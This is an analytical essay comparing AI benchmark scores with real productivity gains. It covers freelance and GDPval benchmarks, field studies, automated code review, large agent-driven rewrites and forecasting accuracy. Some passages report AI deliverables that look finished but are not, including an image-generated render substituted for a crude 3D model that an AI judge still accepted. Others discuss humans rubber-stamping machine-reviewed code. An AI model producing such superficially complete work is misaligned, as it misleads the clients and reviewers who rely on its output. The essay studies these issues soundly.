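Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Remote Labor Index* from paid freelance work. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, bought samples of their past projects, filtered them and added some work from elsewhere, ending up with 240 projects worth about $144,000. Each has a brief, the input files and the professional's finished version. The average project took 28.9 hours, four times as long as the average GDPval task, and the median took 11.5 hours. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

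Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects the AI passes. The team first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything.

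At launch the best agent, Manus, completed six of the projects, or 2.5%. These were among the cheaper ones, worth $1,720 in total. GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Most of the failures were basic. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

These failures have little to do with unclear requests, because the researchers made sure that every brief contained enough information to do the job. They also dropped projects that needed contact with the client or a team, so an AI that scored 100% might still do worse than people on freelance work in general.

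### Where the scores stand in late 2026

The automation rate has climbed quickly. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. By autumn Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, or about 50 projects each.

Some of the rise comes from a better setup. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety did not rerun the older models this way, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement is due to the models.

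The current top score on GDPval is less clear. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, give a top score of 74% in February 2026, for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article. The best direct comparison is therefore from February, when the top score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%.

### Why 74% and 4%

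The lower score is not necessarily the true one, and little of the difference comes from work that GDPval leaves out. Both benchmarks supply complete instructions and allow one submission without questions or feedback.

The larger difference is in what the AI has to produce. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and the results are usually documents, spreadsheets or slides. Evaluators had to be able to judge each Remote Labor Index project in a web viewer, which ruled out work such as back-end programming and favoured 3D models, video, audio and graphic design. AI was much weaker at these. At launch, it succeeded mainly at audio editing, logos and other images, report writing, collecting data from websites, and simple interactive charts. Tools mattered as well, since Photoshop and some other standard design programs don't run on the Linux machines the agents used.

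Project length does not consistently explain where AI fails. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate stays flat or rises slightly as projects get longer. In July 2026, AI still could not do some jobs that professionals finish quickly, such as transcribing music, but it completed some that take professionals a long time in minutes. On GDPval, however, win rates fall as tasks get longer, so the effect of length depends on the mix of work.

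This is a problem for forecasters who extrapolate time horizons from software to the rest of the economy, because the method works only if longer tasks are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety gave up fitting horizons to its data because longer tasks were not harder. Progress outside software may still be fairly predictable by other methods. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers to measure AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that AI improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks.

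So the low launch score on the Remote Labor Index is mostly evidence about capability. It showed that good results on text and code did not carry over to other digital work. Brand and Burnham also examined APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks that comes closer to testing specification. It hides the relevant files among unrelated ones, so the AI has to work out what matters. The top score in February 2026 was 30%. But its creators also used AI to make the tasks harder, so the low score may have little to do with the unrelated files.

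### An automated judge that was too generous

The closest equivalent outside software to METR's study of maintainers comes from the Center for AI Safety, which tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge opened both versions of a project and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The center set the judge's threshold so that its total acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then used the judge to evaluate two newer models.

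| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge passed every project that people accepted, people would have rejected about 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed and 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests. The Center for AI Safety and METR results aren't quite comparable, because only METR corrected for how often reviewers reject good human work.

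In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made the picture with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. Anyone who opened the 3D model would notice this, but the judge had trouble operating the software. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could track progress even though it greatly exaggerated how well they performed.

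The error was also larger for newer models. The judge was accurate on older models only because the researchers had tuned it to them, and it was off by a factor of two to three on the newer ones. One explanation is that better models more often produce work that looks finished but isn't. If so, automated scores outside software may become more misleading as models improve, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

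### Support agents and consultants

Benchmarks can't show what happens when people use AI in their jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), one of the best-known field studies outside software, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, change or ignore. Access to it raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average.

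This measure captures more of the work than most measures of programming do, because an agent gets credit only when a case is closed. The hour therefore includes finding out what the customer means, reading the suggestion and correcting it. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The study shows a real gain, but it doesn't include a benchmark score for the same work, so it can't show how far a score would have overstated that gain.

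In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) describe a randomised trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks about developing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. These were set tasks with clear instructions, as in the early programming trials, and the gains were similarly large.

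Another group of consultants got a problem that looked like ordinary consulting work but was designed to be hard for GPT-4. They had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with notes from interviews. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without. They could have checked the AI's reasoning or ignored it, so many evidently failed to catch its mistakes. This is good experimental evidence that skilled people can fail at verification, although we can't tell from one problem how often this happens in their normal work.

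### Pay and hours in Denmark

If AI made office workers much more productive, the gains might eventually show up in their pay or hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for such effects by linking chatbot surveys to Danish administrative records. The first version of their research, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations at 7,000 workplaces, surveyed in late 2023 and 2024. The study compared how pay and hours changed for workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots and for those that did not.

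In the latest version of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and ruled out effects larger than 2%. The result holds for heavy users, early adopters, workplaces that invested substantially and workers who reported large gains.

The null result is precise, but it covers pay and hours, not output. In the study's first version, workers reported saving about 3% of their time on average. If that were accurate and employers passed a third of it on as higher pay, earnings would rise by about 1%, too little for the study to detect. Recorded hours wouldn't fall either if salaried staff used the spare time for other work. The records therefore rule out a large effect on pay but not a modest gain in output. They also cover only the first two years of chatbots, before capable agents existed.

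The finding more relevant to specification, verification and integration is that employers created new tasks in producing content, overseeing AI and integrating it. Some people who adopted chatbots also moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful. A benchmark that times only the AI's answer would leave out the work of overseeing it.

More recent US data do show a change in employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. The Lab does not regard the matter as settled, and other economic changes could have contributed to the fall as well as AI. OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, *Work at the Frontier*, reports larger budgets and more hours for AI-related freelance projects. Both companies have an interest in that result,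 and larger budgets don't show how much more the freelancers produced.

### Workslop

A person may save time by using AI to write a report while the colleague who receives it loses time interpreting, correcting or redoing it. In September 2025, researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab called this kind of output "workslop", which they described as work that "appears polished but lacks real substance" (Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025).

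Their evidence is an online survey of full-time US desk workers. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* gives these results:

- 40% had received workslop in the previous month.
- Each incident took about two hours to deal with.
- The cost was $186 a month per employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people.

The last two numbers are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop. Averaged over all workers, the cost is about $74 a month, or 1.5% of a $5,000 monthly salary. That would cancel half of a 3% time saving like the one Danish workers reported, but it is small compared with the 15% gain among support agents.

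These findings rest on respondents' own judgments that a colleague's document was AI-generated and empty, and on their later estimates of how much time it took up. People also wrote bad memos before AI, and the survey didn't measure how much time those wasted. One BetterUp page gives the sample as 1,004 workers and another as 1,150, and the company sells training that it presents as a solution. The survey is reasonable evidence that many workers are annoyed by AI-written material, but poor evidence of how much time it wastes.

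The mechanism is plausible even if the amounts are wrong. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, people check too little when someone else bears the consequences of their mistakes. A sender who forwards an unread report is in that position, and a study that timed only the sender would show a large time saving. The support agents' employer avoided this measurement problem by counting resolved cases.

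### Where the gap is likely to be small

Benchmark scores should be a better guide to practical gains where people can check the output quickly, agree on what counts as good, and don't lose much when an error gets through. These three predictions follow from the arithmetic of delegation, but most of the studies outside software don't test them.

Reviewing an AI's attempt at a GDPval task takes about 27% as long as doing the task by hand. Evaluators of the Remote Labor Index needed 11.4 minutes for projects that had taken an average of 29 hours, which is less than 1%. They could compare the AI's work with a professional's version, which a client wouldn't have. A client who could check as quickly without one would save time by trying the AI first, even if it nearly always failed. Running the AI also costs money. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, while its 15.8%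 success rate on projects worth an average of $600 gives an expected value of about $95. Nobody has tested whether AI brings larger gains in jobs where checking is faster.

Experts also disagree about quality. GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, and when other experts reviewed comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its answer in about 23% of cases. So one client could accept work that another would reject. Competing and later models might do better in occupations where experts agree more, but Patwardhan and colleagues did not examine this. They found that the best models nearly matched experts in government, retail and wholesale work and lagged in other sectors, but did not establish why.

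The cost of errors is the least studied of the three. GDPval's severity ratings show how often GPT-5 made terrible mistakes, but not how much those mistakes would have cost, and wrong answers in the Boston Consulting Group trial did not affect real clients.

The studies do test two related conditions directly. GDPval's shortened prompts show that scores based on complete instructions overstate how well the AI does for people who give vague ones. The consultants' results depended heavily on whether the task was within the AI's abilities, and they could not reliably tell whether it was.

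## Can AI take over the specifying and checking as well?

Specifying and checking limit productivity only as long as people do that work, and AI has begun to take it on. Coding agents can ask their users questions before they start, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviews overtook human ones soon after the order to double output. Whether this removes the limits depends on how well AI does the work. So far it does best where an existing program or set of tests determines what counts as correct.

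### Working from incomplete instructions

Researchers can measure how much good instructions matter by removing part of the instructions from a fully specified task and comparing the results. *AM-Bench* (2026) does this with the goal, the context and the constraints, leaving information out of some versions of a task and making it ambiguous in others. The benchmark records whether the AI agent completed the task, respected the constraints and succeeded overall, and how many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) it used.

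Unclear goals lowered agents' completion rate by 57.2 percentage points compared with full instructions, averaged over versions where the goal was missing and versions where it was ambiguous. With a drop of that size, an agent that completes 80 of 100 fully specified tasks would complete about 23. Unclear context mostly made agents use more tokens, 66,600 more on average, without improving their success rate. Unclear constraints made agents less likely to respect them.

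Breaking a constraint may be the worst of these failures, because the work looks finished. Suppose a manager asks for a faster sales report but forgets to say that the database must stay as it is. The agent may speed up the report by changing the database, and the manager will find out only by checking, which takes up the time saved on instructions. *AM-Bench* also found that missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, although it sometimes raised completion or reduced token use. This may be because an agent doesn't spend time on constraints it doesn't know about.

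Artificially vague requests can be vaguer than real ones. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) made an underspecified version of each issue in SWE-bench Verified to measure how much an agent recovers by asking questions. It compared these versions with real issues that annotators had marked as underspecified. The real ones had more code snippets, error messages, file references and steps for reproducing the problem, along with half-finished sentences. Some real issues were just as vague, but the drop in success on generated issues probably overstates the drop on typical real ones.

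The details that real users tend to include are also among the most useful. *Asking What Matters* (2026) let an agent ask a simulated user one round of questions before coding, and estimated how strongly each kind of information was associated with success across 700 underspecified software issues. It used Shapley values, which divide credit among factors by averaging what each one adds across every possible order of adding them. Error information ranked first, followed by implementation details and the configuration of the user's system. Abstract statements of the goal ranked lower.

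That seems to contradict *AM-Bench*, where unclear goals did so much damage. A likely explanation is that an error message implies the goal of making the error go away. A request for a new feature or a market analysis implies much less about what the person wants. Results from bug fixes may therefore understate how much vague goals hurt other kinds of work.

Answering an AI's question usually takes the user less time than dealing with a failure. In the formula for delegating a single task, a question that takes the user c minutes to answer saves time on average if it raises the AI's chance of success by more than c/h, where h is the number of minutes the task takes by hand. A three-minute question has to add more than five percentage points on a one-hour task, but only half a point on a ten-hour task. The formula ignores time spent waiting for an answer, which matters if an agent stops to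 ask something at midnight. Asking more is not always better. *Asking What Matters* found that excess questions could waste the user's effort without improving the result, because any useful answers came with irrelevant or unusable material.

Simulated users also make asking questions look easier than it is, because they can answer from a complete description, while a real user can answer only what somebody has already decided. In the scikit-learn case, the user who noticed the ignored setting didn't know what should happen to it, and the developers worked that out in discussion. Experiments with simulated users can test whether an AI finds out what people want, but not whether it helps them decide. The better evidence on that is the class of business students who used AI to build prototypes and change direction.

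Newer benchmarks make the exchange with the user longer. Asuka-Bench gives coding agents incomplete requests and refines them over several rounds, and Dialogue SWE-Bench tests coding agents in conversation. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), a paper on whether agents achieve the outcome a user wanted, cites these and others.

### How accurate automated code review is

Studies of automated review usually give a model a pull request and compare the faults it reports with a list of known ones. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) sets out the standard measures. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the model reports. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model needs both to score well. If a change has eight faults and four of the model's ten comments each identify a different one, the model's precision is 40%,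 its recall is 50% and its F1 is 44%. The paper also weights faults by severity, so that one critical fault counts as much as eight minor ones.

Review tools did poorly on these measures in 2025. *SWR-Bench* (2025) found that even the best techniques combined with the best models were not ready for practical use, mainly because of false alarms. Some combinations averaged more than seven false alarms per pull request. If each takes two minutes to dismiss, a developer who opens 44 pull requests a month, as active developers at He and colleagues' company did, would lose about ten hours a month.

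*From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested a harder version of the job, in which the model follows a change through several rounds of discussion and revision, finding defects and keeping track of which ones later revisions have fixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best in most programming languages, with a reasonable balance between precision and recall. Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 made few reports and missed many defects. The existing review tools used as baselines also had consistently low recall, because they struggled with defects that become apparent only as the discussion and the code develop. These models are all about a year old or more, and the leading models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

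*SWE-Bench++* (2025) compares AI reviewers directly with people, although the reviewers were vetting candidate benchmark tasks, not code changes.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | Sound cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93% | 92% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 37% | 15% |
| Senior human reviewer | 96% | 99% | 31% |
| Lead human reviewer | 96% | 96% | 31% |

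The AI reviewers' precision is less impressive than it looks, because the figures imply that about nine in ten cases should have been flagged. A reviewer who flagged everything would have had a precision of 89%. The other two columns show the differences between reviewers better. Claude Sonnet 4 caught almost as many problems as the human reviewers did, but it wrongly flagged twice as many sound cases. GPT-5 rarely flagged a sound case, but it missed 63% of the problems.

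These differences matter if a firm wants to use AI to decide which changes people need to read. Suppose 20 of every 100 changes are faulty and each model performs as it did in the table. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the filter, people would read about 68 changes, and one or two faulty ones would go unread. With GPT-5, they would read about 20, and 13 faulty ones would go unread. A better model could improve on both filters, but the firm would still have to choose how many faults to accept in return for less reading.

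Adding AI reviewers helps only if they catch faults the others miss. Suppose an AI author makes 20 faulty changes in every 100, and each reviewer independently catches 70% of the faults it sees. One reviewer leaves six, and a second leaves fewer than two. Now suppose the author and all the reviewers misread the request in the same way, which causes five of the 20 faults, and no reviewer catches those five. One reviewer then leaves between nine and ten faults, a second leaves about six, and further reviewers can't bring the total below five.

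Few studies have directly measured how often AI authors and AI reviewers make the same mistakes. The closest evidence comes from the Center for AI Safety's AI judge, which accepted more than twice as many AI-made freelance projects as human evaluators did. Shared blind spots would produce that result, but the judge also had trouble operating the design software, which may explain much of the gap. Shared mistakes seem most likely when the author misinterprets the request, because the reviewer reads the same words and lacks the same unwritten context. A reviewer that runs the code and measures the result has at least some evidence that doesn't depend on interpretation.

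### Judgement without quick feedback

Some work has no list of known faults to compare against. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR included a few open-ended tasks of this kind, related to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR employees considered none of the AI's designs in the evaluation-design task useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Faisal also reports that METR judged none good enough to use, but adds that it rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", after rating every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both accounts can be right if the bar is lower than the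 standard METR would set for using an evaluation in its own research. If so, the models improved noticeably in a year but had not yet produced a design that METR would use.

Progress on such tasks may be slower than on programming because, as Epoch AI noted, developers can most easily train models on answers that a computer can check. Progress is also slower to measure, since METR's staff had to score the evaluation designs themselves. With so few judgement tasks, it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported a similar gap in the same week, with its models doing worse on the real tasks its employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original set.

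Slow progress in judgement need not hold back automation for very long. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post, models AI research as a chain in which researchers try ideas in small experiments, run the best one at full scale, and hope the result is valuable in practice. How much of a gain survives depends on "transfer" and "validity". Transfer is the share of the small-scale gain that still appears at full scale, which researchers can check by running the larger experiment. Validity is how well the measured gain carries over to real applications, which is much harder to check. A benchmark score that rises without making the model more useful is a failure of validity.

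The post assumes that for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI's judgement about transfer improves by three standard deviations, as in the AI Futures Project's model, but its judgement about validity improves by only half a standard deviation. With these rates, AI outperforms the top experts in February 2029, 20 months later than the June 2027 date the model gives if both kinds of judgement improve by three standard deviations. The rates are assumptions, and the post's author built the model with help from Claude Fable 5.2, so the exact dates mean little. The calculation is more useful as an illustration of how faster progress elsewhere in the chain can make up for much of the weakness in one stage, provided that stage improves at all.

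### Why two large rewrites went so fast

In 2026 AI agents rewrote two large programs at a speed that seems hard to reconcile with all this. One was Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote it in the Zig programming language, then used agents to move it to Rust, a language that catches many memory errors early. In Bun's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner writes that he was tired of worrying about crashes. He also discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that much of the rewrite used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

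According to a Russian news report, *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), the agents converted 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May. Sumner set up about 50 automated workflows, which ran as many as 64 copies of Claude at once. In each workflow, one agent wrote code, two others looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections. At Anthropic's list prices the work would have cost about $165,000, and Sumner estimated that three developers would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

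The old program served as most of the specification. An agent unsure how the new code should handle an unusual input could look at what the old code did. The old program's tests provided much of the verification. Before the team merged the new version, it passed the whole existing test suite on six platforms, with no tests skipped or removed. Sumner's team was already running those tests with a memory-error detector on every change, and feeding Bun random inputs around the clock to provoke crashes. In the delegation formula, s and v were both tiny for each piece of code, and a failed attempt used only some computing time, so the agents could keep trying until the tests passed.

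That is unusual, because somebody had already done the work of specifying. Bun had been in development for five years, and its tests recorded many of the decisions made along the way. Each FrontierCode task took 40 hours to create, which suggests that writing such a record from scratch takes a lot of work.

Even Bun's tests did not catch everything. Users or developers found 19 regressions (things that worked before the rewrite but not after), which the team says it has fixed. About 4% of the new code is marked "unsafe", which means Rust does not apply all of its usual checks there. The benefits to users were modest compared with the size of the job. The team reports 128 bugs fixed, a program about 20% smaller on Linux and Windows, and a speed-up of 2 to 5% in some tests.

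GitHub took a different approach when it moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) reports that the new version has 800,000 lines and that a rewrite of this size would not have been affordable before agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes a migration that took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. The old and new parts worked together through an interface that lets JavaScript programs call code in other languages, so GitHub could replace one part at a time and keep releasing the product.

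Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the GitHub rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. One person could not have reviewed it in the ordinary way. The average pull request would have added more than 6,000 lines, about a hundred times the median at the company that He and colleagues studied. To read every line once, a lone reviewer would have had to cover about 11,000 lines each working day, or 23 a minute for eight hours. The reviewers must have relied heavily on the tests and the old program, and probably concentrated on the riskiest parts.

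### After the code was finished

Converting Bun to Rust took 11 days, but the new version was slow to reach ordinary users. Sumner had announced that it would ship on 7 July. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found no release by 27 July, 11 weeks after the last one. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists further postponements up to 17 August. By then 106 days had passed since the rewrite began, about ten times as long as the conversion took. GitHub's gradual migration took 101 days from start to finish, and GitHub kept shipping releases throughout.

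The comparison is a little unfair to Bun, because Sumner's team also used the time for other work. The team wrote in late July that the new version fixed more than 3,000 issues. A preview was available, and Anthropic's Claude Code was already running on the Rust version. But people who wanted a stable release still had to wait after the conversion was finished.

Meanwhile, agents were producing changes faster than the project could handle them. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. By mid-August the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests in total, according to Piirainen, who quotes Sumner as saying that most of them now "come from Claude prompting Claude". These counts are a rough guide, because agents can open duplicates and experiments that nobody intends to merge. Still, one would expect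 the queue to grow once the work went beyond copying the old program. A bug fix or new feature has no earlier version to compare with, so someone has to decide whether it is wanted and correct.

### Who answers for the result

Even if AI reviewers become more accurate than people, people may still need to be involved because somebody has to answer for the result. The programmer Armin Ronacher makes this case in *The Final Bottleneck*. Writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, so reviewers could keep up. Now that agents write code much faster, review queues grow without limit unless a project restricts what comes in, and some projects automatically close pull requests from people they don't trust. The alternative is to let machines review what machines write. But Ronacher holds that a machine cannot be accountable, so people have to be, and for that they need to understand what the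 machine produced.

If that is right, human understanding is a weak link that better AI cannot remove. AI can also explain code, so people may need less time to understand a change, but they still need some. Output can then grow only as fast as people can understand it.

Ronacher also sees how the requirement could become empty. By the time a change reaches a person, the most capable machine available will already have reviewed it. Customers' complaints will go straight to agents, other agents will check the fixes, and people will "rubber stamp" them in the morning. A reviewer who approves code without understanding it catches almost nothing that the machines missed, yet still takes up time and leaves a misleading record that somebody checked. Some of the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company may have followed careful reading, but the records don't show which ones.

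The disagreement is therefore about whether people must understand something to be responsible for it. In many businesses they don't have to. Ronacher gives the example of the textile industry, where an individual weaver was once responsible for a bad piece of cloth. After mechanisation, the factory was responsible and replaced the cloth. A software company could similarly promise refunds and quick repairs without anyone having read the code. Ronacher thinks accountability might move up from the individual to the company in this way, but does not see how it would happen.

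Moving it upwards would also worsen the incentive problem that Huang and colleagues modelled, because individual workers would bear even less of the harm from a missed error. The company would then need another way to deal with errors, such as inspecting a sample of changes closely or undoing bad ones quickly.

A rule that people must understand AI's work could also be used to slow AI development deliberately. ronbodkin's model divides researchers' time between implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing agents, and the post proposes giving them extra work under such a rule to pace development.

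The factory approach suits software whose failures are easy to detect and reverse, such as a photo editor that users can update overnight. It is a poor fit for a program that controls a medical device, because fixing the program doesn't undo harm to patients. A better AI reviewer would reduce errors in such programs, but someone would still have to decide when the evidence was good enough to rely on.

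## Have benchmark-based forecasts been too fast or too slow?

Forecasters who rely on benchmarks have to guess how much the work that benchmarks omit will slow things down. By late 2026, some of those guesses are old enough to check. Benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue have mostly risen faster than people expected, while some productivity forecasts have been too high and others too low. Inside the AI companies, the tasks that AI reliably finishes are much shorter than benchmark trends imply, yet at least one company seems to be improving its models faster than most experts predicted.

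### Forecasts of scores and revenue

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected more progress than most people, but he predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Models reached 94% by September.

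METR's first time-horizon trend was also too slow. Extending its 207-day doubling time from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 gives about 13 hours for November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours, which the old trend would have reached about seven months later. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about METR's later revision, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold in the original estimate.

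Even people who follow these measurements closely have been surprised. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made forecasts for 2026 that new models exceeded within weeks. It is hard to judge how far off the forecasts were because the estimated horizons of individual models are so uncertain.

Some forecasters then overshot. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon and estimated 87 hours for the new model. That is more than three times the longest horizon METR reported for any public model in November. The two figures are based on different tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the extrapolation was too high.

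Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has also grown faster than forecast. Todd reports that superforecasters expected them to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a test score because customers are paying. But many of them may be paying for gains they have yet to see, so revenue could exceed forecasts without customers producing much more.

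### Forecasts of productivity

In METR's early-2025 trial, developers and outside experts predicted that AI would save a lot of time, but it slowed the developers down. It is too early to judge Acemoglu's ten-year forecast.

In 2026 some experts underestimated how much progress at AI companies would speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up either, until it assessed Anthropic and found progress running at about twice the earlier rate.

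In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reported that September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached the goal. The definition sets no minimum success rate, though the system's usefulness depends heavily on how often it succeeds at such tasks.

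### Benchmark horizons and real tasks

Naam bases the claim that real work lags benchmark forecasts more than thirtyfold on a comparison of two figures for the same AI models, both at an 80% success rate. The first is a time horizon on METR's scale, converted from the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of performance on many benchmarks. The second is the length of real task that the model completes for its developer's own staff. The benchmark figure is 33 times longer than the real one at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google. With the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario instead, the ratios are 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

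Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and the benchmark horizons behind the ratios of 33 and 41 must be a little over six hours.

Six hours is close to the 80% horizon that METR's measurements imply. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 6.8 hours. The 26.7-hour estimate is harder to defend. If it is an 80% horizon, the 50% horizon would be 107 to 160 hours, several times longer than anything METR reported for public models. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore probably too high.

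Google's figure comes from the October 2026 documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam says Google is only starting to publish this kind of data, so OpenAI's figures are the better test.

### How OpenAI measures success

OpenAI's researchers give tasks to coding agents during their normal work. An AI classifier then checks the sessions for evidence of whether the agent succeeded and estimates how long a person would have taken. OpenAI counts only tasks whose outcome the classifier can establish.

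OpenAI updated the results in November in a second report with the same main title. The first two rows below show the success rates without human intervention, taken from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last two rows come from fitting METR's S-shaped curve to those rates, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
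|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The fitted 80% horizon for October is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios, but it is extrapolated far from the data. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes, not 33 times. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast, while the 80% horizon barely moved.

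These fits are sensitive to small changes in the rates. If the true March rate for the longer tasks had been 11% instead of 13%, the 50% horizon would have doubled about every seven months and the 80% horizon would have shrunk between March and October.

### Why short tasks still fail

An AI can improve quickly on long tasks and still fail many short ones if something other than length makes the short ones hard. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Mixing different kinds of work like this flattens the curve of success against task length, because success depends on the kind of work as well as its length.

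Some requests may also be impossible. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers hand over can't be done by anyone, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea can't work. Take an AI with a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours on the possible tasks. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which lowers its 80% horizon to about 65 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls only to about 18 hours. Naam discusses impossible tasks as an objection to the comparison, and they could explain much of the difference between the results at 50% and at 80%.

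Benchmark designers are right to remove impossible tasks, because failing them doesn't show a lack of skill. In paid work, though, someone has to spend time finding out that a job can't or shouldn't be done, and that is part of specifying it. An 80% horizon on real tasks is therefore a poor measure of an AI's ability, but a fair measure of how long a task its user can delegate without checking.

### Is the comparison like with like?

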